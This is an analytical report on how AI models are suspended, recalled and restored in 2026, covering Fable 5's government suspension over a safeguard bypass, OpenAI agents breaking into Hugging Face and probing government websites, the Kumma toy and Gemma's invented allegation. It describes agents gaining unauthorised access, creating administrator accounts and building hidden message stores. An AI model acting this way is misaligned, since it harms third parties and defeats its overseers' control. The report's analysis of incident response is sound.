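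For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The only public account of this testing is Anthropic's summary. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group.

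The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not give the rate, but even a low one could affect many people. For example, if 100 of a million coding requests were malicious, a classifier that caught 99 of them and wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless requests would produce 9,999 false alarms, about 99% of everything it blocked.

A fallback model makes these mistakes less harmful. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The user usually gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and knows which model wrote it, which matters to someone checking code or comparing the two models. Anthropic had planned to hide a similar switch for requests about developing AI, but reversed that decision after complaints.

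The fallback limits danger only if the older model is less dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, so sending it a blocked request may not prevent the behaviour that led to the suspension. The fallback does keep the user from any greater ability that only Fable 5 has, which Anthropic says is the purpose of its safeguards.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to notify it of significant bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these measures the government required, so another provider could learn from Anthropic's account what was enough in this case, but not the minimum required. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked the department in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo's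 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### Whether the finding justified the order

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model,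 and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion in their conversations about the bypass.

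Anthropic objected that Amazon had found a narrow weakness that exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same. Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every bypass, so recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

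Some outsiders thought Anthropic had brought the problem on itself. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the company had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the public version might carry much of the same risk if users could easily get past them. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* also described public release as the underlying problem, because people can bypass a model's guardrails. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed what he called Amodei's fearmongering.

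More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Krikorian objected that the government had published no threshold for switching off a model, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision. The EU's power to order a withdrawal is at least based on published law written for AI models.

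The legal basis for the order was also in doubt. The department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5's users receive its answers, but never its weights or code. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology.

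The strongest argument for a brief suspension is that a narrow bypass may be the first sign of a wider one. On 12 June officials had a warning from a major technology company and an assurance from a provider with a lot of money at stake. Neither showed how far the weakness went. Pausing the model long enough to find out would have been a reasonable precaution.

The case for a longer suspension depends mainly on whether other available models could do the same things. If they could, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline, while legitimate users lost a great deal. The published tests support Anthropic on this point, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government has not published any of its own.

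Mistrust made agreement harder. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. But when officials give no technical reasons for restricting a company they are already fighting, outsiders cannot easily rule out a political motive.

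### A severity scale for bypasses

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to judge the severity of a bypass, or "jailbreak", and proposed scoring each one on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | The model significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
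| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

In a more detailed draft published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained how to combine the scores. Their sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass with zero capability gain is rated level 0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers may raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it.

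The capability gain from a bypass depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same behaviour would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect it.

By Anthropic's account of the June finding, Fable 5 did nothing that other models could not do, so the finding would also have rated 0. Officials who believed the finding unlocked Mythos's abilities would have rated it much higher. The scale would not have settled the disagreement, but it would have made clear to both sides that the way to test their claims was to give other models the same task and compare the results.

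If a bypass is scored by comparison with other tools, its score falls as competitors release more capable models, even though an attack that uses it could do just as much damage. Each provider could then defend its weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's. Providers also have a financial interest in low scores, so somebody independent should at least check the serious cases.

The proposal gives less detail on how to respond to a score. Anthropic promised to start preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks. But when it announced the scale, it did not specify a level at which it would suspend a model or restrict it to trusted users. By comparison, each FDA recall class has a usual recall depth.

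Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to draft the scale, and Anthropic has invited other providers to join. None appears to have publicly adopted it. Amazon's agreement would matter particularly because its researchers made the June finding and its chief executive thought it serious enough to raise with the White House.

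## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what was stopped and what kept running

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, less than two weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked for this harm, whereas the order against Fable 5 concerned what people might do with the model. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI paused some training both times, but it kept GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model involved in the July intrusion, available to the public.

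### What OpenAI stopped

A security alert reached OpenAI's staff at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began stopping the test at 17:37, according to the company's technical report (OpenAI, August 2026). Over the following weeks OpenAI stopped much more than the test.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The cybersecurity test in which the intrusion began | 19 and 20 July | Still off in the report of 26 August |
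| Advanced models running code or using internet tools on research computers | Immediately after the incident | Returned task by task, under tighter controls |
| The research prototype and related models | By 23 July, except for one version that ran until 29 July | Locked away |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| The largest planned training run of that kind | Date not given | Still on hold on 26 August |
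| Training of the latest models, for a second time | Within hours of the disclosure on 25 September | No end date given |

The research prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion. It was also the easiest to withdraw, because OpenAI had never meant to release it and no customer lost a product. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access. The FDA's recall exclusion for products that never left the company's control would suit agents badly, because the prototype stayed on OpenAI's computers but still did damage elsewhere.

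OpenAI staff reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version in light use and shut it down six days later. A provider can correct every copy on its own servers only if it knows which versions are running.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. Astra had no part in the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. It is therefore impossible to tell how long OpenAI would have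 paused over the intrusion alone. Smaller training runs continued throughout, and OpenAI said the pause covered only some research and no customer-facing products.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available

Sol was OpenAI's most recent public model when the company acknowledged the intrusion, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the events did not affect the availability of its products, so Sol evidently stayed online.

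OpenAI's reasoning rests on how the tested version differed from the public one. To measure the most that its models could do, the company had run them without its usual classifiers and system prompts, and without "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into off-limits computer systems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs that OpenAI rechecked.

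This is a reasonable basis for a partial withdrawal. OpenAI stopped the version without safeguards and kept the version with them. But it published these results five weeks after acknowledging the intrusion, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. If OpenAI had no stronger evidence in July, it kept Sol running on its engineers' judgement.

A hundredfold drop may also leave a lot of harm. If 100,000 in a million runs went wrong without safeguards, about 1,000 would still go wrong with them. The true number is probably far lower, because ordinary work should give an agent much less reason to break into anything than a hacking test does.

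The safeguards also differ between products. OpenAI measured the hundredfold improvement with the software behind ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The figure may not apply to agents built through the API, because developers write their own instructions for those. OpenAI recommends auto-review to Codex customers but does not describe it as compulsory. It could have limited long unattended tasks in the API until it had tested them there, without restricting ordinary chat.

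The comparison with Fable 5 gives reasons both for and against keeping Sol online. Amazon's researchers had got around safeguards on the public version of Fable 5, whereas OpenAI had switched Sol's off on purpose, which favours keeping Sol online. But Sol had taken part in a real intrusion, while nobody had publicly shown that the bypass of Fable 5 had led to an attack. A government order took Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI made its own decision about Sol.

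### Who heard, and in what order

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

| Date in 2026 | Notice |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models may be responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges this publicly and names GPT-5.6 Sol |
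| 28 July | OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on four other services, and that it is notifying the services' owners |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes the training pauses |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses its agents' activity on government websites, having warned the agencies involved |

OpenAI staff acted quickly after receiving the 19 July alert and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The public explanation took longer. Fortune (2026) noted that when Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI published its full account 36 days after its first acknowledgement.

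ChatGPT's users did not need to do anything, because the intrusion did not affect their data or the answers they received. The people who needed a notice had no connection to the product. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, the other services had to check the accounts that agents had used, and a software supplier had to repair flaws that the agents had found. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised the company's users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs into an account.

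These organisations were not in the supply chain that a recall notice normally follows. OpenAI was itself a customer of one of them, Hugging Face, and first contacted it on 17 July out of worry about its own data. A provider in this position has no mailing list for its warnings. It has to work out from its agents' records whose systems they reached, and anyone missing from those records gets no warning.

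In September, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Transluce also found activity on other federal and state websites that it could not always trace to OpenAI, which suggests that an organisation that finds an unfamiliar agent in its logs may not know which provider to contact.

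The harm in the confirmed cases seems to have been slight. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had not accessed nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI says it notifies organisations when it finds a possible effect on their systems, even without a security breach. That low threshold is sensible, since the recipient of a needless warning spends some time checking records, while a missed warning can leave a stolen key in use.

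OpenAI had been less open earlier in 2026, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Researchers found about 17,000 posts there. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters revealed it, and that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

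The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, might not have required a report on the July intrusion either. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Its reporting duty covers serious events such as a loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The intrusion began inside a structured test and did its harm outside it, so a developer could argue that the exemption applied.

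### The conditions for starting again

OpenAI had already restarted its cybersecurity tests once that month. On 27 June an alert led responders to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised them that stopping it was unnecessary. After a related outage, OpenAI closed the security gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents again had unauthorized internet access. Closing the known gaps was necessary but did not show whether the agents could find others.

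The conditions in August were stricter. Research tasks could resume one at a time, after OpenAI had moved them to better isolated computers. Before starting its largest training run, the company wanted smaller runs to test its safeguards and provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. The September condition was even vaguer. OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). There appears to be no public account of when OpenAI ended that second halt or on what evidence.

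OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met these conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and repairs. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behavior and what went wrong in July, but they did not assess whether OpenAI was ready to resume training.

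Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause but argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars instead of waiting a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Forlini wrote that missing details about the intrusion made the new safeguards hard to judge, though OpenAI published many of those details eight days later. Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

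Other officials asked about the earlier warnings. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected during previous tests, and warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection law. Representative Casar complained that OpenAI still had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission.

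OpenAI's new rule for stopping work addresses part of this criticism. Its monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the 27 June test, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, would have continued only if somebody could show that it was safe. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

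In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved. The company turned the observed failures into new tests, which offer a more concrete standard for restoring service. Improving the model's results on those tests made it safer in actual use.

### What a rollback leaves behind

When OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the faulty behaviour stopped in new conversations. Replacing an agent's model does not correct the unfinished tasks, working keys, stored notes or changes to other people's systems that the agent can leave behind.

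In July OpenAI had to stop the test runs already under way and separately block new ones. Stopping those runs interrupted little useful work, but a customer's agent might be halfway through paying 200 invoices when its provider suspends the model. If a fallback model starts again from the beginning, it will pay some suppliers twice. Unless the agent is doing serious harm, the provider should let it record what it has finished before stopping it.

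Withdrawing a model does not disable the keys it obtained. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access, which withdrawing the prototype alone would not have prevented. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's own systems.

Stored notes can also pass bad behaviour from one agent to the next. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. Repairs in early July had wiped an earlier set, but agents built a new one within days. Part of the problem was in the model itself, because serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during training that contributed to the prototype. OpenAI therefore also stopped the models derived from the prototype.

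OpenAI could not undo the damage at Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its machines, replace its credentials and examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Sol agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, and going back to an older version of Sol would not have made the data private again. OpenAI did remove material that its agents had left on another company's service, after preserving it as evidence.

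Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave the company access to its programme for cyber defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for the details of the attack and $100 million of computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A recall normally offers a repair or refund to the product's owner, but nothing to other people whose property the product has damaged.

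## Kumma and Gemma: products and copies held by others

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. In two cases from late 2025, part of the correction depended on others. Kumma, a talking teddy bear, used an OpenAI model, but the toymaker FoloToy sold the bear and dealt with the families who bought it. Google had published the weights of its Gemma models, so it could remove Gemma from its website but not from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

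### The tests of the bear

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys but could fully test only three. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report that Kumma had the weakest safeguards. The bear cost $99, and FoloToy, a Singapore company, gave no age range for it. It ran on GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page.

In short exchanges about adult topics, Kumma usually gave some information and then changed the subject. It also told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. Kumma behaved much worse in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. After the testers mentioned one sexual topic, the bear brought up others without prompting, including role play between a teacher and a student. OpenAI had acknowledged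 three months earlier that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a toymaker that tested only single questions could easily have missed the worst behavior.

The tests show what the bear could do but not how often it did so in real homes. The testers were adults who kept pushing for answers, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The bear's answers also varied from one try to the next.

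The other two toys, Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot) and the Miko 3 robot, refused more often. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may also have used an OpenAI model. If so, much of the difference came from what each toymaker had added to the model. That would support cutting off one deployer instead of withdrawing GPT-4o from every toy, as long as someone checks the other toys.

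### Eleven days off sale

PIRG, a consumer group, published its report on 13 November 2025. FoloToy halted sales of Kumma, and the following day OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off the company's access to its models, according to Futurism. FoloToy then halted sales of all its products. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for policy violations, but it was PIRG that made this violation public.

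OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children* reports that the toymaker promised to audit the model's safety, the content filters, data protection and safeguards for children. On 24 November the company announced that its toys were returning to sale. It described the audit as "a full week of rigorous review", according to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Futurism that a week seemed "on the short side".

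FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says the company strengthened its content rules, narrowed the topics the bear would discuss and sent the changes through its cloud service. It gives no test results and no standard the bear had to meet before sales resumed.

The best evidence that the repair worked came after the bear was back on sale. Cross tested it again in December, and it deflected her original questions about sexual kinks and matches. She called this "kind of the bare minimum", according to Mashable's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026). FoloToy treats the result as outside validation, which is partly fair, but a company can block published questions without fixing the tendency behind them. A better test would use new topics and run for an hour, because the first version failed an hour in.

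In 2026, PIRG tested seven other toys. Two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that their filters, too, became less reliable as conversations continued.

### Which model the bear used after the suspension

OpenAI's suspension should have made it easy to say which company's model was not in the bear. Instead, the evidence conflicts.

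| Source | What it suggests about the model |
|---|---|
| FoloToy's website, as reported by AFP | A chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance |
| FoloToy's website, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* | GPT-4o |
| The owners' web page in late November, described by Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* | A choice of models that included two versions of GPT-5.1 |
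| The same page in December, as Cross saw it | GPT-5.1 still on the list |
| OpenAI, in reply to Mashable in January 2026 | It had never reversed the suspension |

Landymore inferred from the list that OpenAI had restored access, which was reasonable before OpenAI denied it. The list may have included old entries that no longer worked. Or FoloToy may have reached the models through another company, since platforms for building chatbots often connect to several providers. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, did not answer Mashable's questions about this, and OpenAI did not explain how its models could appear to work in the bear.

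If an intermediary did supply the models, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's account without cutting off its access through the intermediary. A provider can check for this by using the product after the suspension, as Cross did, and by asking its resellers whether they serve the same company. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* points out, so outsiders could not tell what FoloToy had to do to end it.

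### Families who already had the bear

Halting sales of Kumma did not affect the bears already sold. CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) includes Wang's statement that the company had withdrawn the whole range. Neither that statement nor FoloToy's own announcements mention a message to owners, a refund or advice to stop using the bear in the meantime. FoloToy may have written to owners privately, but there is no public sign that it did.

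There also appears to be no account of what the bears did when OpenAI cut off the model. They may have stopped answering, or FoloToy may have moved them to another model without the families noticing. An owner could also have chosen a different model on the web page. The options during PIRG's tests included the Mistral model that had explained how to light a match. Suspending the developer ended OpenAI's part in the harm, but it would have protected a child only if the bear stopped answering or its replacement model was safer.

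A provider that cuts off a toy's access to its model should therefore find out what will replace that model. If the toy can switch models, the provider could ask the deployer to disable conversation until somebody has tested the replacement. The deployer could refuse, since it would already have lost access, so it would be better to put this requirement in the original contract.

FoloToy was well placed to notify families. It sold Kumma through its own website, so it should have had an email or delivery address for most buyers, and owners used its web page to set up the bear. OpenAI could have given FoloToy a short notice to forward, with the dates of the fault, the kinds of topic involved and advice to talk to any child who had used the bear. OpenAI could also have asked FoloToy to confirm that it had sent the notice. EU law puts some duties to inform on providers and sellers, but a contract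 can require these steps in any country.

Notifying families is harder when the toymaker sells through shops. In 2026 Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the toys PIRG had tested, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). A warning about one of those toys might have to pass from the model's provider to the toymaker, then to the shop, and then to the family. Like the retailers' move, California's planned pause on chatbot toys for under-16s, due to start on 1 January 2027, is aimed at sales.

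### Google removes Gemma from one website

Gemma is a family of models that Google publishes for developers to download, adapt and run. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about how Gemma had answered when asked whether she had been accused of rape. The model had invented an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn wrote that none of it was true and that the campaign took place in 1998, according to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. The links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles.

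Google announced late the same day that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, notes that the announcement came only hours after the letter and that Google was vague about its reasons. The removal applied only to AI Studio, and developers could still use Gemma in their own products.

*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025), quotes at length from her second letter, which describes Google's reasons. According to the letter, the company had distinguished "consumer products" from "developer models". It had also argued that all language models sometimes invent facts and that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough.

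That makes some sense. A developer can connect a model to reliable records, or use it only for jobs such as translation that don't involve questions about a senator's past. Someone who types a question into a website may believe the answer without checking it. Withdrawing Gemma completely would also have interrupted many harmless products.

The weakness in Google's distinction is that developers build products for the public. The distinction concerns who gets the model from Google, but the harm depends on who reads its answers. Blackburn wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and concluded that the model "has not been contained". She also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent allegations when given the same question. One question is a small test, but it suggests that Google had ways of reducing the problem that did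 not reach Gemma's users.

She said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. The figure probably counts downloads rather than people, since one developer may download several versions and automated systems often download the same files more than once. It doesn't measure how many copies were in use, or how many answered questions about real people.

Blackburn told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have stopped offering Gemma, which would have slowed the spread of new copies, but existing copies would have kept working. A court case could not directly affect those copies either. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI. If Starbuck wins, providers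 will have a stronger reason to test models before publishing them.

### What a provider can do about copies it does not control

Cloud resellers are the easiest to deal with because they have a contract with the provider. The contract can set a deadline for switching off a faulty version, perhaps 24 hours, and require the reseller to forward notices to its customers. The provider should also keep an ordinary customer account with each reseller to check that the correction has arrived. Sharing the names of suspended developers would make it harder for them to return through a reseller. But a developer suspended by mistake would then be shut out everywhere, and would need a quick way to appeal.

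Many deployers fix their product to one dated version of a model because an unexpected change could break the product, so corrections to the newest version never reach them. Developers could still use old versions of GPT-4o, for example, for months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. An end date for every version limits how long a known fault can stay in use, and short planned outages beforehand can alert customers who missed the emails about it. For a dangerous fault, the end date may be a year too late, so the provider needs the right to retire the version early or filter out its harmful answers.

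To use that right without causing new harm, the provider needs to know who depends on the version. A register of deployers could record which version each one uses, what the product does, whether children use it, whom to call at night and which fallback the deployer has tested. The provider's logs can show the version but not the product's purpose, because requests from a teddy bear may look like requests from any other chatbot. After Kumma, Landymore found similar toys still on sale and asked whether OpenAI had vetted them (*Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*). With a register, OpenAI could have listed and tested every such toy.

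Requiring a form from every small developer would burden them, so the provider could limit the full entry to products for children, medicine and other sensitive uses. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested a stricter version to Mashable, in which deployers complete training or certification before they get access. OpenAI's looser approach is to require deployers to follow its policies, hold them solely responsible for what their products produce, and warn or suspend those that break the rules. Chien objects that by the time OpenAI acts, "the damage has already been done".

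The register could be private and still work for sending notices, but a public one would also let parents and researchers see which other products share a faulty model. This is hard to find out now, and Murray and colleagues could not establish which model Miko 3 used. Mashable found that OpenAI's licensees need written permission to reveal that they use its technology, although those on its developer platform may name a specific model.

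Modified copies need separate checks. Developers often train a model further on their own examples, and a later repair to the original does not change their version. The extra training may have removed the fault, left it unchanged or made it worse. If the modified copy runs on the provider's servers, the provider can trace it to the original and test it. For copies elsewhere, the provider can publish the test questions for developers to run. The provider should count a copy as uncorrected until it passes.

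Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can only try to persuade others to stop using a faulty version. It can release a corrected version and post a warning on the download page that names the affected versions, describes the fault and explains how to test for it. It can also ask websites that host copies to display the warning or remove the files. Careful developers will act on the warning, but people who want the faulty behaviour will ignore it. The most effective step is to offer the model on the provider's own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, and to correct the faults that users find.

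Open weights appeal to users partly because the provider cannot recall them. No provider or government could have switched off the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July intrusion, whereas Claude Fable 5 disappeared from its customers' products in one evening.

### A completion rate for AI

A completion rate for AI should count every deployment, meaning each product or installation that runs an affected version, and not only those on the provider's servers:

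Completion rate = 100 × corrected deployments ÷ affected deployments still in use

A deployment counts as corrected when it has passed a test for the fault or the faulty function no longer runs. If its owner has permanently shut it down, it is excluded from both the number corrected and the total. Unlike the vehicle formula, this formula includes unreachable deployments in the total. The provider should report them on a separate line because they may still be doing harm.

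Suppose a provider discovers that a model gives wrong doses for children's medicines. It replaces the model on its own servers the same day. A month later, it has these invented figures:

| Where the model runs | Affected deployments in use | Corrected | Daily requests, in millions | Requests to corrected copies, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own servers | 700 | 700 | 50 | 50 |
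| Cloud resellers | 150 | 120 | 20 | 16 |
| Partners' own machines | 50 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Unreachable downloads (estimate) | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 100 | 68 |

The provider has corrected 100% of the traffic on its own servers, but its completion rate is 84% (840 of 1,000). Leaving out the unreachable downloads would raise the rate to 93% (840 of 900) without making anyone safer.

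Only 68% of requests go to a corrected copy, because the uncorrected deployments are busier than average. The provider should report this figure too, since a hospital system that answers a million questions a day matters more than an abandoned student project. The provider can also use the table to decide what to do next. The partners have 30 uncorrected deployments, which handle 8 million requests a day, so phoning 30 companies would achieve more than emailing everyone again.

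The estimate for downloaded copies is the least certain. If they handled 60 million requests a day instead of 20 million, the share of requests going to corrected copies would fall from 68% to 49%. A provider with no good estimate should publish the rate for the deployments it can reach and say that it does not know the rate for the others.

Google could have reported a rate of 100% for Gemma in AI Studio, but it had no obvious way to count the downloaded copies still in use. FoloToy's toys depended on its cloud service, so the company could have published how many bears had connected since the update and how many had not. A bear that had been switched off since the update would count as uncorrected until someone switched it on and it passed the test.

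## Choosing what to suspend, whom to tell and when to restore

Early in an incident, a provider must decide which surfaces to switch off and whom to warn, with much less information than it will have once it can distribute a correction and calculate a completion rate. Later, it must decide what evidence would justify switching the surfaces back on. Companies rarely publish their reasoning about these choices, so the incident below and all its numbers are invented.

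A provider updates its model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. On Tuesday at 3 p.m., a pharmacist reports that the model told a customer on a blood thinner that ibuprofen was safe to take. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and staff soon find more answers like it. The model runs on four surfaces:

- the provider's own app, with 10 million sessions a day on every subject
- a button in a pharmacy chain's app, with 100,000 sessions a day, nearly all about medicines
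- a hospital tool that answers nurses' questions with the help of the hospital's drug database
- the API, which software companies use mostly for coding and customer service

### A formula for each surface

Whether to suspend a surface depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that a session produces a dangerous answer, h the average harm from such an answer, and b the average benefit of a session. If the provider suspends the surface, a share s of its users will move to another surface, where the chance of a dangerous answer is q.

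If the surface stays on, each session is worth b − p·h. If the provider suspends it, the users who move get b − q·h, assuming that the other surface is equally useful, and the rest get nothing. Suspending therefore helps when s·(b − q·h) is greater than b − p·h, which rearranges to:

p·h − s·q·h > (1 − s)·b

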